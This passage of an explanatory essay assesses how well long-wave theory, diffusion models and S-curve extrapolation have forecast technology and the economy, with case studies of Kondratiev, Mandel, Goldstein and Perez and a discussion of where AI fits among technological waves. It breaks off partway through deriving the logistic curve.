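# How well theories of technological waves and diffusion have forecast, and what that means for comparing AI with past technologies

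## What do these theories predict, and how can they be scored?

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines and methods people will invent, how well they will work and how fast they will spread. The National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), traced its modern form to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and proposed follow-up research. Armies still use such forecasts to choose what to develop, and companies use them to decide when to build a factory. Economists try to predict how a new technology will affect growth and work. Predictions of this kind about artificial intelligence draw mostly on four bodies of theory.

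Long-wave theory is the most ambitious of these theories. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev described swings of about 50 years in prices and other economic series, and Joseph Schumpeter later tied the swings to clusters of major innovations such as railways and electricity. Forecasters using the theory take a long record of prices, output or inventions and choose dates for the start and end of past waves. They then predict roughly when the next boom or slump will arrive and, in some versions, which technology will drive it.

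The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, describes first purchases of a single product. In the model, some people buy independently and others imitate earlier buyers. Three numbers determine the sales curve: the strength of independent buying (p), the strength of imitation (q) and the eventual number of buyers (m). A forecaster estimates them from the first years of sales, or takes p and q from similar products if there are no sales yet. The resulting curve gives yearly sales and the date and height of the peak.

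In S-curve extrapolation, the forecaster takes a series that has grown so far, such as the share of households with a telephone or the efficiency of an engine, and assumes that its growth will speed up, pass an inflection point and flatten out at a ceiling. The method does not model buyers' behavior. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe fitting a curve to the historical points and then extending it. The forecast depends on choosing a suitable curve, and the usual choice is the symmetric logistic.

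The fourth approach uses the history of one or more general-purpose technologies to forecast the size and delay of a new technology's economic effect. General-purpose technologies are those that people use across the economy, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions. The standard cases are steam, electricity and the computer. For example, someone might forecast that AI will raise productivity only after some decades, because factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors. The past cases used for such a forecast are its reference class, and a single case chosen for its likeness to the new technology is an analogue. Any new technology belongs to many possible reference classes, and choosing among them is both a philosophical and a practical problem.

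### From invention to economic effect

These theories don't all forecast the same thing, and treating them as if they did causes a good deal of confusion. A technology's path to affecting the economy has at least four stages: someone makes a working version (invention), people or firms acquire it (adoption), they use it a little or a lot (intensity of use), and output, prices or jobs change as a result (economic effect).

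*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) illustrates the difference between predicting that a technology will exist and predicting that it will be widely used. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was correct, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong, and they still aren't. The difference between adoption and intensity of use is harder to see because surveys often don't measure it. A firm that buys an AI system for every employee counts as an adopter even if the employees open it once a month.

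The Bass model covers adoption, and strictly only first purchases, so even a perfect Bass forecast doesn't predict productivity. A forecaster can fit an S-curve to any stage that yields a series of numbers. Long-wave theories and comparisons between general-purpose technologies mainly predict the last stage, so they rely on hidden assumptions about the other three. Errors in those assumptions can cancel out. A forecaster who expects adoption to run twice as fast as it does, and each user to gain half as much, will get the total about right without discovering either error.

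In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) deliberately chose which stage of a technology's development to score. They counted a predicted weapons technology as having arrived if a fully tested system existed, was on sale, or was in even experimental use in any technologically developed country. They ignored how widely armies had fielded it because they considered fielding dependent on politics and war. This choice is defensible, but it made the forecasters' task much easier than predicting adoption would have been.

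### Why a good fit proves little

All four approaches can be made to match history closely, but a close match is weak evidence that they can forecast. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through any set of points, and forecasters usually choose the type of curve after looking at the data. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that a model that fits its training data well "will not necessarily forecast well." The problem is especially severe for long waves, because industrial history is only long enough to contain about five of them, and the theorist chooses where each one starts.

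The remedy is an out-of-sample forecast, which is tested on data that played no part in building it. The cleanest way to do this is to make a forecast and wait for the outcome. Since that can take 30 years, researchers often run a hindcast instead, making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what followed. Bailey, Bui and colleagues did this for the prices of 62 technologies, "pretending to be at a given time in the past" and forecasting up to the present.

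It is difficult to hindcast without using later knowledge, though. A researcher in 2026 who hindcasts from 1980 knows which technologies mattered, may be using statistics that agencies revised later, and may already have seen which model does well on this period. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) documents a similar problem in which web searches restricted to pages from before an event still returned information from after it, making the forecasting system look much more accurate than it was. Forecasts sealed in advance avoid these problems, but they are rare. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reviewed attempts to spot new scientific fields early and found mostly tests on past data, with very few forecasts that had been sealed and later judged.

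An out-of-sample test also needs another forecast for comparison. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, made testing against reasonable alternatives the core of his procedure. The usual alternative is a baseline, a simple rule such as "the recent trend continues." M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, show that a baseline can be hard to beat. They used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to predict jumps in 204 technical capabilities. Some of their models used only the past record of each capability's frontier. Adding twenty indicators of product mix, competition among manufacturers and changes in the range of products on sale did not improve the forecasts, although economic theory gives reasons to expect these factors to matter.

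### Measuring the error

For quantities such as sales, the commonest measure is the mean absolute percentage error. Take each miss, ignore its sign, divide by the actual value, and average:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|A_t - F_t|}{|A_t|}$$

Here $A_t$ is the actual value in year $t$, $F_t$ the forecast and $n$ the number of forecasts. Suppose a company sold 80,000 units of a device two years ago and 100,000 last year. An analyst forecasts the next three years, and the baseline simply adds another 20,000 each year. In thousands of units:

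| Year | Actual | Analyst's forecast | Error | Baseline | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 132 | 10% | 120 | 0% |
| 2 | 160 | 176 | 10% | 140 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 200 | 300 | 50% | 160 | 20% |
| Mean | | | 23.3% | | 10.8% |

The analyst's average error was 23.3%, compared with 10.8% for the baseline, a simple rule. The ratio of the two errors (23.3 / 10.8 ≈ 2.2) is easier to compare across products than either error alone, and a ratio below one means the forecast beat the baseline. Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposed a scaled error of this general type as the standard measure.

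Percentage error favors low forecasts, because an underestimate can be off by at most 100%, while an overestimate has no limit. It can also be very large when actual values are small, as in a technology's first years. If a forecast predicts 10,000 sales and only 2,000 occur, the error is 400%. For forecasts of dates, researchers count the years between the predicted and actual dates, since a percentage of the calendar year would be meaningless.

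### Which forecasts count

A forecast can test a theory only if it has a date, is specific enough to be wrong, and was made before the outcome. Luke Muehlhauser's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, gives examples of forecasts that can and can't be scored. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against the actual figure of about 370. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored, because nobody defined how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and that anyone can score well by predicting only easy things.

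Forecasters can also push back their dates. In 1961 the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook showed the Soviet economy on course to overtake the American one. According to *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, later editions repeated the analysis but moved the overtaking date further into the future each time, and by 1980 it was 2002 to 2012. The fair way to score these forecasts is to check each edition against its own date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this kind of scoring easy by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space flight on 1 January 2018, some of them reaching to 2050. A year later he began grading them annually without editing the original, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard* (2019).

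People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true and forget the rest. Newspapers in 2014 celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 forecasts for the world fifty years on, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored the whole set. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate all 100, and it judged fewer than half of them good and timely. An article covering only the successes would still look impressive. A successful forecast should therefore be judged alongside everything else the same person or method forecast, and if the full list is lost, a famous success is little evidence of forecasting skill.

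The National Research Council's committee argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it comes true. This standard has some merit for a military planner trying to avoid surprises. But it is harder to show that a forecast improved a decision than to check whether something happened by the predicted date. Accuracy is also the more relevant test when people disagree about whether AI will follow the path of electricity, because they disagree about what will happen.

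### What happened to technology forecasts in general

A few researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes, from publication type to region, affected the accuracy of about 300 forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon did. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when something would happen, while experts did best on whether it would happen at all. The study counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years either way. By that rule, Kott and Perconti report, 38–39% of forecasts reaching up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of longer ones. A 2012 extension to 1,055 verified forecasts found the same advantages for numerical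 trends and short horizons, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to study only forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. She and her colleagues extracted 769 from 16 documents, judged 761 specific enough to assess, and checked 435. About a third of those succeeded under the same 30% rule. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time (38 of 80), those from models 38%, those from scenarios 30%, and those from expert opinion 16% (10 of 61). Forecasts about the economy did worst of any field, at 18%, which suggests that the last of the four stages is hard to predict.

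The ranking of methods is less reliable than its precise figures make it look. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, and half of the quantitative ones came from a single United Nations document on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. The ranking therefore partly reflects differences between documents and subjects, not just between methods. Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. But her test could only reject methods that were clearly worse than guessing, so expert opinion passed with a success rate of 17%, calculated after she dropped twelve outliers. Trends, models and scenarios did score well above 21%.

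The success rate in Mullins's study barely varied with time horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20, and 36% beyond that. But the 30% rule lets a 30-year forecast miss by nine years either way, and that wider margin helps guesses just as much. Mullins calculates that a guess succeeds about 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at 30, so the forecasts were far better than guessing at ten years and not much better at 30. Muehlhauser finds the guessing model unconvincing and warns against drawing any major conclusions from the study. One of his reasons is that it treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first occur. For example, a 1967 population forecast for 2000 was counted as a 35-year miss because the researchers dated the predicted condition to 1965.

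Kott and Perconti's result is much more favorable. They took 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, drawn from sources that included a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. The average score across 637 assessments was 0.76 out of 1. Several choices raised the score. Kott and Perconti graded readiness alone, as described above, gave partial credit, discarded vague statements, and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, which they admit is a serious gap. They also had no baseline. However, the grading took place in 2018, two years before the target date, which may have lowered the score by missing a few late arrivals.

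The scores also depended on how each team handled vague language. Mullins gave vague terms fixed meanings, so "several" meant four to ten, "soon" meant one to five years, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. She excluded statements with "may" or "could" because she didn't consider them forecasts. Kott and Perconti removed the hedges instead, changing "it is possible that X would become available" to "X will be available." A sentence that Mullins excluded for its hedging would therefore have counted as a firm prediction in their study. Even with fixed definitions, 41% of the forecasts Mullins checked needed moderate or heavy interpretation.

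Several of these studies, despite their differences, found that forecasts about computing and information did better than others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication correct, and under half in the other fields. Kott and Perconti's average scores were 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robotics did best, but could not explain why from their data. Albright guessed that forecasters in 1967 could already extend steady trends in the cost and capability of computers.

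## Has long-wave theory predicted booms, slumps or new technologies?

Long-wave theorists forecast the whole economy, often decades ahead, and economic forecasts did worse than those in any other field in Mullins's study. Still, some long-wave forecasts have succeeded. A Belgian Marxist foresaw the end of the post-war boom while it was at its height, and an American political scientist foresaw a peaceful and prosperous 1990s. Long-wave forecasts for the years after 2000 have done much worse, and statisticians still disagree about whether a 50-year wave exists outside prices.

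### What drives the wave

All versions of long-wave theory have an upswing of 20 to 30 years followed by a downswing of about the same length. They differ on the cause, and therefore on what a forecaster should watch.

Earlier writers had noticed long swings in prices, but Kondratiev was the first to call them cycles, as Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev point out in *On Some Aspects of the History of Long-Wave Dynamics Research*. He attributed them to the slow accumulation of capital and its release into railways, canals and large factories, according to Mustafin's *Kondratiev Long Cycles* (2018). These projects cost so much that an economy has to save for years before it can build many of them. Wars over markets and raw materials then make capital more expensive, which helps to end the upswing.

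Leon Trotsky objected in 1923 that the economy's swings are real but aren't cycles, because wars, revolutions and newly opened territories cause them from outside. Kondratiev replied that wars, inventions and gold discoveries follow a rhythm of their own and partly result from the state of the economy. If Trotsky was right, nobody can forecast the next upswing from the dates of earlier ones.

Schumpeter attributed booms and slumps to innovation. In his theory, entrepreneurs introduce new methods in bunches, imitators follow, older firms fail, and a slump begins once the profits have gone. He drew three cycles of roughly 3, 9 and 57 years running on top of each other. Hecht (2023) notes in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* that he never measured how well they matched real data.

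In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch argued that basic innovations, his term for radically new products, should cluster in depressions. He reasoned that when old industries stop growing and safe investments become scarce, businesses become desperate enough to try them.

The economic historian Carlota Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, counts five technological revolutions: the first factories from the 1770s, steam and railways from the 1830s, steel and heavy engineering from the 1870s, cars and mass production from the 1910s, and information technology from the 1970s. Each has two periods, installation and deployment, which last 20 to 30 years each according to a summary by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2024). During installation, investors invest heavily in the new technology and usually create a bubble. A crash follows, then a turning point in which governments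 write new rules. If the rules are good, deployment begins, and the technology spreads through the whole economy in a "golden age."

*The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989-2004*, by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, reviews a version of the theory centred on war. He noticed that price spikes over several centuries coincided with wars between great powers. In this version, large wars cause inflation and drain economies, and weak economies then limit the next war. In his statistical work, production turns up or down first, and war and prices follow 10 to 15 years later.

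### Do the waves exist?

In the 1920s Kondratiev examined 25 series of prices, wages, interest rates, trade and output, mostly British, French and American. If a series grew over time, he first fitted a smooth trend to it. For British pig iron output per head, the trend was

$$y = 193.3 + 2.28x - 0.0556x^2$$

where $x$ counts the years. He subtracted the trend from the data and averaged what was left over nine-year windows, to remove ordinary business cycles. The result showed about two and a half waves, with price peaks near 1814, 1873 and 1920.

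The averaging can create waves by itself. Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute in Moscow, proved in 1927 that a moving average of random numbers can produce regular-looking cycles. Neighbouring nine-year averages share eight of their nine years, so they can't differ by much, and the averaging smooths random jumps into long swells.

Fitting a trend can also produce apparent waves. If the trend is a cubic curve fitted by least squares, the deviations from it must change sign at least four times, whatever the data. That gives at least five alternating stretches above and below the trend, or two and a half waves. Kondratiev fitted a cubic to English prices from 1780 to 1914, and two and a half waves in 135 years works out at 54 years each. The raw price curves show similar swells, so his price waves aren't just a product of the fitting. But waves in the deviations are weak evidence,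 especially for output, where the raw curve mostly just rises.

When Dmitry Oparin, Kondratiev's chief Soviet critic, extended some of the series into the 1920s and fitted new trends, the waves changed in timing and size. When he removed price changes from the wage and trade figures, the waves in those series disappeared. *The Long Wave Debate 3*, a chapter of Goldstein's 1988 book, surveys some 60 years of tests, including Oparin's. Goldstein found that researchers broadly agreed on waves in prices since 1790 but were split over output. Six Marxist economists had compared growth in upswings and downswings and always found that it alternated between faster and slower. But they mostly chose the start and end of each phase separately for each series, often at a local peak or trough, which makes growth alternate almost automatically. When Bieshaar and Kleinknecht fixed the dates in advance for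 eleven national series, they found at best weak waves, only after 1890, and none in Britain.

The most damaging result in Goldstein's survey concerns prices, where the theory is strongest. Van Ewijk used spectral analysis, which measures how much of a series' movement comes from cycles of each length. In data from 1770 to 1930, prices in Britain, France, Germany and the United States all showed a cycle of 50 to 60 years. He then extended the data to 1977, which was close to an out-of-sample test of the theory, and found "no trace" of the cycle.

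Later work hasn't settled the matter. The economic historian Solomos Solomou found that growth from 1850 to 1973 moved in swings of about 20 years, not 50. In 2003, Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen found that basic innovations clustered somewhat more than chance would produce, but not in regular waves. In 2010, however, Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel reported a cycle of 52 to 53 years in world output from 1870 to 2007. They calculated that such a strong cycle would arise by chance only 4 to 5% of the time.

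Tausch (2013), in *The hallmarks of crisis*, ran similar tests on each of 31 countries, with mixed results. Cycles of around 60 years were clearest in Argentina, Canada and Russia. Eight other countries showed some sign of cycles longer than 35 years, and the rest showed no good evidence. He also found some support for the waves in world industrial output since 1741.

Hecht reanalysed Kondratiev's original data with an unobserved components model, a more flexible method that estimates the trend and several cycles at the same time. The long cycles in 16 series averaged 49.3 years, close to Kondratiev's 50, but ranged from 39 years for English cast iron to 61 for French prices. The French price series covers only 67 years, so the estimate of its cycle length rests on barely more than one cycle. This is not a test on new data, because most of the figures are the ones from which Kondratiev got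 his 50 years. The same method gave a cycle of 16 years for English wheat prices from 1600 to 1790, and about 50 years for English wholesale prices from 1661 to 1790, over one and a half cycles.

The trouble underneath all this is that history is too short. Goldstein's dating of the industrial period has troughs in 1790, 1848, 1893 and 1940, so the three complete waves lasted 58, 45 and 47 years. Their average is 50, with a standard deviation of 7. If wave lengths vary at random around a fixed average, the 95% range for the next one is

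$$50 \pm 4.30 \times 7.0 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 50 \pm 35 \text{ years}$$

That puts the next trough after 1940 anywhere between 1955 and 2025, a range longer than the wave itself. Observing a fourth or fifth wave would narrow the range, but not enough to tell a boom decade from a slump decade.

Spectral analysis is limited by the same shortage. Korotayev and Tsirel used a 137-year record, which contains two cycles of 69 years or three of 46. Such a record can't separate a 52-year cycle from either very well. Van Ewijk thought the method needed at least three full cycles and said it would take another century or two to collect enough data.

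Older data don't help much either. Goldstein's earlier dates, which begin around 1500 and rest mainly on food prices, put the troughs 30 to 68 years apart. A spectral study of French prices from 1500 to 1790 found no cycle of the right length.

### Early forecasts: Kondratiev, Mandel and Mensch

A theory with shaky statistics might still forecast well, so long-wave theory's dated predictions need a separate check. Mustafin reports that Kondratiev told a meeting in Moscow in January 1926 that an industrial crisis would hit the United States before the end of 1927. A mild American recession began in October 1926 and lasted about a year, but the great crash came in 1929, two years after his deadline. His argument was that share prices were close to their peak, which had little to do with 50-year waves.

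Ernest Mandel's forecast is much better. Mandel (1964), in *The Economics of Neo-Capitalism*, dated a long upswing from 1940 and wrote that it would "probably come to an end sometime during the 'sixties." In lectures a year earlier, quoted in *After the golden age*, he had called it the "1940-1965 or 1940-1970 cycle." This was a bold forecast because Western Europe and Japan were growing faster than ever, and anyone extrapolating the trend would have predicted continued rapid growth. Mandel later recalled that many readers were still sceptical when he expanded the argument into a book in 1970–72.

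Mandel was right that the boom would end. American industrial output grew 5.0% a year from 1947 to 1966 and 1.9% a year from 1967 to 1975. Growth fell from 8.9% to 4.6% in the six original members of the European Economic Community, and from 9.6% to 7.9% in Japan. But these are Mandel's own figures, and he chose 1966 as the dividing line. Most economists date the end of the boom to the oil crisis of 1973, so his forecast, which looked no more than six years ahead, was at least three years early. It counts as a miss under the 30% rule that Fye and Mullins used.

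It's also unclear how much credit long-wave theory deserves for Mandel's forecast. His main reason was that full employment would push up wages and squeeze profits. West Germany had run out of refugees to hire, and its employers were already replacing workers with machines, so industrial employment fell in early 1963 while output rose. If growing automation then held back wages, he argued, consumers would be unable to buy everything the new factories could make. This argument doesn't depend on 50-year cycles. He used the long wave to give a rough date, which was the weaker part of the forecast.

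Mensch forecast that the next burst of basic innovations would centre on about 1989. Supporters can point to the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed that year, and to the lithium-ion battery and digital mobile phone networks, which reached the market in 1991. But Intel released the microprocessor in 1971, at the end of a long boom, and Perez treats that release as the start of the information revolution. Mensch's theory puts inventions of that importance in the depths of a slump.

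Mensch's forecast can't be scored properly because researchers don't agree on what counts as a basic innovation or when each one happened. The economist Edwin Mansfield complained that Mensch's list left out the electronic computer and the birth control pill but included the zip fastener. Mensch dated the diesel locomotive to 1934, during the Depression, while Mansfield preferred 1913. Goldstein reports that Clark, Freeman and Soete re-dated the inventions in Mensch's sample and found that most of the innovations fell in the recovery, not the slump. Jacob van Duijn's separate list has 11 innovations for the depression years 1930–37 and 15 for the recovery of 1938–48, and he concluded that recoveries favour innovation. But both periods average about 1.4 innovations a year, so his list doesn't favour either the slump theory or the recovery theory.

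### Goldstein's forecasts, before and after 2004

Goldstein's case is the most useful because he published forecasts and later checked them. In 1989 he laid out four phases of a wave and dated the most recent price peak to 1980. By his scheme the world was in a "stagnation" phase. He expected a "rebirth" to follow, perhaps from the mid-1990s, with faster growth, low inflation, high real wages, plenty of innovation and little military conflict. Goldstein remembers that this ran against conventional opinion. Ronald Reagan had sharply increased military spending, and inflation had climbed from 1.8% in 1986 to 4.5% in 1989. The financial magazine *Barron's* interviewed him in 1988 under a subtitle about the "Nifty '90s."

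Reviewing the forecast in 2004, he concluded that the theory had shown "strong predictive power." He checked three US measures. Military spending fell as a share of output through the 1990s, consumer price inflation stayed low, and output per person grew at a steady 3% or so a year for nine years from 1992.

This was a success, and the most impressive part was the forecast about military spending. The American defence share had started to fall after 1986, but few people in 1988 expected the Cold War to end as quickly as it did. The inflation forecast was easier. American consumer prices rose by an average of 3.6% a year from 1983 to 1989 and 3.0% a year in the 1990s, so predicting that inflation would stay near its recent rate would have done nearly as well.

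Goldstein's prediction about growth is harder to judge. The American economy grew about 2.8% a year from 1980 to 1991 and 3.8% from 1992 to 2000, which is the acceleration he predicted. But the first period includes three recessions and the second has none. During the boom of 1983 to 1989, within the period he called "stagnation," growth was about 4.4%. Goldstein acknowledged that his chart showed growth becoming steadier more than it showed growth speeding up, and that he didn't know what to make of it.

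He also moved the start of the upturn from "perhaps the mid-1990s" to 1992 after seeing the data. The theory is about all the leading economies, and Japan, then the second largest, went from fast growth in the 1980s to near-stagnation in the 1990s. Testing the theory on the United States alone therefore makes it look more accurate than it is.

The same paper also made forecasts, so he can be judged a second time, on events he couldn't have known about. He called the timetable a baseline projection and said he had no particular reason to think the timing would hold exactly. Under his scheme, an "expansion" phase was now due, in which production, investment, prices and war would all rise while innovation stood still. A "war" phase would follow.

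| Projection in 2004 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Inflation begins a long climb around 2005 | US inflation was 3.4% in 2005, −0.4% in 2009 and 1.8% a year on average in the 2010s. It reached 8.0% in 2022 and fell to about 3% by 2024. |
| Strong growth leads to a production peak around 2015 | The worst recession since the 1930s began in December 2007. US output grew about 1.7% a year in 2005–2014 and about 2.5% a year in 2015–2024. |
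| Military spending rises from 2001, and war peaks in the late 2020s | US defence spending rose from about 3% of output in 2001 to 4.7% in 2010, then fell back to about 3%. World military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. |
| Prices peak around 2030 | Too early to score. |

The growth forecast was wrong. The 2008 crisis came in years when production and investment were forecast to rise together, and it hit hardest in the rich countries that the theory is about. According to Tausch's figures, output per person between 2007 and 2011 fell 2.6% in the United States, 6.6% in Italy and 15.5% in Greece, while it rose 41.6% in China. Production did not peak near 2015 either, and American growth was faster in the decade after that date than in the decade before.

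For about 15 years, inflation did the opposite of what Goldstein expected. Central banks spent most of the 2010s trying to push it up to their targets. Its jump in 2021 and 2022 is hard to accept as the expected upswing arriving late. Production was supposed to turn 10 to 15 years before prices, and the gap between 1992 and 2021 is 29 years. The jump followed a pandemic that had disrupted supply while governments handed out large sums of money, and the war in Ukraine then raised energy prices. Inflation also dropped most of the way back within two years, whereas Goldstein had expected a climb lasting decades.

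Alternatively, 2022 itself could count as the price peak, eight years ahead of schedule. The 30% rule allows a 26-year forecast to miss by up to 7.8 years, so this would almost pass. But it would mean that the climb from 2005 to the peak, which is most of what the theory describes, never took place. If inflation rises well above its 2022 level around 2030, Goldstein will have a much stronger case.

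His warning about war has held up better than anything else on the list. In 1988 he named the 2020s as a danger zone, and he repeated the warning in 2004. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine started the largest war in Europe since 1945, and world military spending began its steady rise in 2015, the year his war phase was due to begin. But the indicator he used, the American defence share, rose and fell before that phase started. He also meant wars in which great powers mobilise against each other, and his peak isn't due until the end of the decade.

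The forecast of stagnant innovation could be judged right or wrong, depending on whether one measures inventions or their effect on output. The 1989 definition doesn't specify which. American productivity growth slowed after about 2005, and the slowdown lasted through the 2010s, but the same years brought the smartphone and modern AI.

### Perez and the golden age

Perez published her main book in 2002, after the dot-com crash, when many people had given up on the internet. She argued that the crash was part of the normal pattern and that the technology's best decades were still ahead. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson praising her timing. Her prediction was a good one, as billions of people have since come online and internet companies have become some of the largest in the world.

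Perez's golden age has not arrived on schedule. She dates the start of the information revolution to 1971, so an installation period of 20 to 30 years should have ended by about 2001. The crash came on time, but deployment, with its broadly shared prosperity, didn't follow. The magazine strategy+business, in *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*, used her theory to suggest that the slump that began in 2007 might be about to end. In the titles listed under *Articles and Blogs* on her website, the golden age was "at our doorsteps" in February 2021 and "long delayed" by June 2022. In 2024 Perez wrote that information technology had brought the world to the threshold of a golden age. A note in the site's *In the Press* section, beside an August 2025 article, places the present at a turning point, about 25 years after the crash that was supposed to lead into one.

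Paul Samuelson similarly kept moving the date when he expected the Soviet Union to overtake America, though Perez has never published a date. Perez (2021) also says in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* that the golden age will come "only if governments unleash it" with the right policies. This condition is politically sensible, and the mass-production boom after 1945 did owe a lot to governments. But it means that if the golden age never arrives, the failure can be blamed on governments and is not evidence against the theory.

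In his newsletter Stratechery, Thompson uses the same phases to consider a different reading, in which the two decades after the dot-com crash were the golden age. If so, deployment is nearly over and a new revolution is due, whereas on Perez's reading deployment has barely begun. The theory has no measurement that would show which reading is wrong.

### A sequence instead of a clock

Many defenders would say that most of these criticisms misread the theory, which they think describes an order of events whose phases can vary in length. Goldstein makes a version of this argument about the statistics. He thinks spectral analysis finds so little because it looks for cycles of fixed length, whereas methods that allow phases of varying length find more. Kondratiev also called his cycles probable, not certain, and said that a social law holds only while the conditions behind it last.

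The comparison between economic recovery and pregnancy has some merit. Recovery has no fixed length, but both go through stages in order, and knowing that order is useful to an economist as it is to a doctor. Perez dates her technological revolutions to 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971, which are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. These gaps are too irregular to date the next revolution precisely. But someone who in 2002 expected the internet to recover from its crash, because railways had recovered from theirs, would have been right.

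Long-wave theory becomes very hard to refute when its phases can vary in length and start date. If phases can stretch, a golden age can be late by any number of years, and if different accounts can start them at different times, a slump in almost any year will fit one of them. Mustafin observes that Kondratiev never named a result that would have made him give up the theory. Tausch collected the dates that contributors to a single 2012 volume gave for the latest or next great downturn. Perez gave 2007, Berry and Dean 2010, Korotayev and Grinin 2015–2020, and Modelski 2030. The pandemic recession of 2020 falls within one of those windows, but a virus caused it, so it doesn't count as a success for a theory about capital and technology.

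Defenders could make the sequence testable without giving it fixed dates. For example, Goldstein's claim that production turns 10 to 15 years before prices can be proved wrong even if nobody knows when the next wave will start. It did badly after 1992. To test Perez's theory, someone would have to say beforehand which numbers mark the start of deployment and how long a turning point can last before the theory is wrong.

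### Does AI belong to the fifth wave or the sixth?

Long-wave authors disagree about AI too. Perez puts it in the fifth revolution, as a possible third stage after microprocessors and the internet. She calls AI a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution, and compares it with plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production and spread to every industry without starting a new age. She defines a technological revolution as a cluster of connected innovations, usually with a cheap new input and new infrastructure. AI on its own is one technology, and it runs on chips and networks from the fifth revolution. She thinks a sixth revolution might eventually combine AI with biotechnology and new materials. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that she gave the same answer when asked directly.

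Others using Perez's framework expect a sixth wave sooner, or think it has started. FreedomLab's *Is a new technological revolution in the making?* (2018) argued that revolutions last about 50 years and that the next should soon become visible. The blogger Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, accepts Perez's phases but treats AI as the core of a new surge, which he says she failed to anticipate. Outside the long-wave tradition, *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, suggests that AI may be a general-purpose technology in its own right, on a par with steam and electricity.

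The forecast depends on whether AI belongs to the fifth wave or opens a sixth. If it belongs to the fifth, its infrastructure is largely in place and broad gains could come within years, provided governments do their part. If it opens a sixth, then by Perez's usual timings the 2020s are the start of an installation period, and the golden age would arrive in the 2040s or 2050s, after a bubble and a crash. A crash wouldn't settle the question, because people who place AI in the fifth wave also expect one. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) takes its warning from Perez.

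Her main reason for placing AI in the fifth revolution is that it depends on earlier digital technology. But every revolution on her list depended on the one before it. Cars needed cheap steel, yet she doesn't include them in the age of steel. She does include electricity in that age because it needed steel for its equipment and cables, although most economists treat electricity as a major technology in its own right, whose benefits took decades to appear.

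The early computer shows that assigning a technology to a wave can tell us little about its future. Perez regards the computers of the 1950s and 1960s as forerunners, which became central only after the microprocessor arrived and a new revolution formed around them. Someone who applied her method in 1960 would have placed the computer in the age of mass production. That would have been correct under her scheme, but it would have given no hint of what computers were about to do.

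## Can the rest of an S-curve be predicted from its beginning?

A forecaster can extrapolate an S-curve from the technology's own record alone, without deciding which wave the technology belongs to. The method has produced many forecasts for specific dates, on subjects from American oil output to the world's mix of fuels, and many of those dates have passed. Its main difficulty is that people want a forecast before the curve bends, when the data give almost no indication of where it will bend.

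### The logistic curve and its ceiling

The logistic curve follows from one assumption about growth:

$$y' = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

Here $y$ is the level reached, such as the percentage of firms using a technology, and $y'$ is how fast it is rising. $L$ is the ceiling, and $k$ is the growth rate the technology would have without a ceiling. The term in brackets reduces the growth rate as adoption rises. It is close to 1 when adoption is tiny, one half when adoption is halfway to the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling.

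To get the curve itself, put everything involving $y$ on one side. Since $\frac{1}{y(1-y/L)} = \frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{L-y}$, integrating both sides gives

$$\ln\frac{y}{L-y} = k(t - t_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

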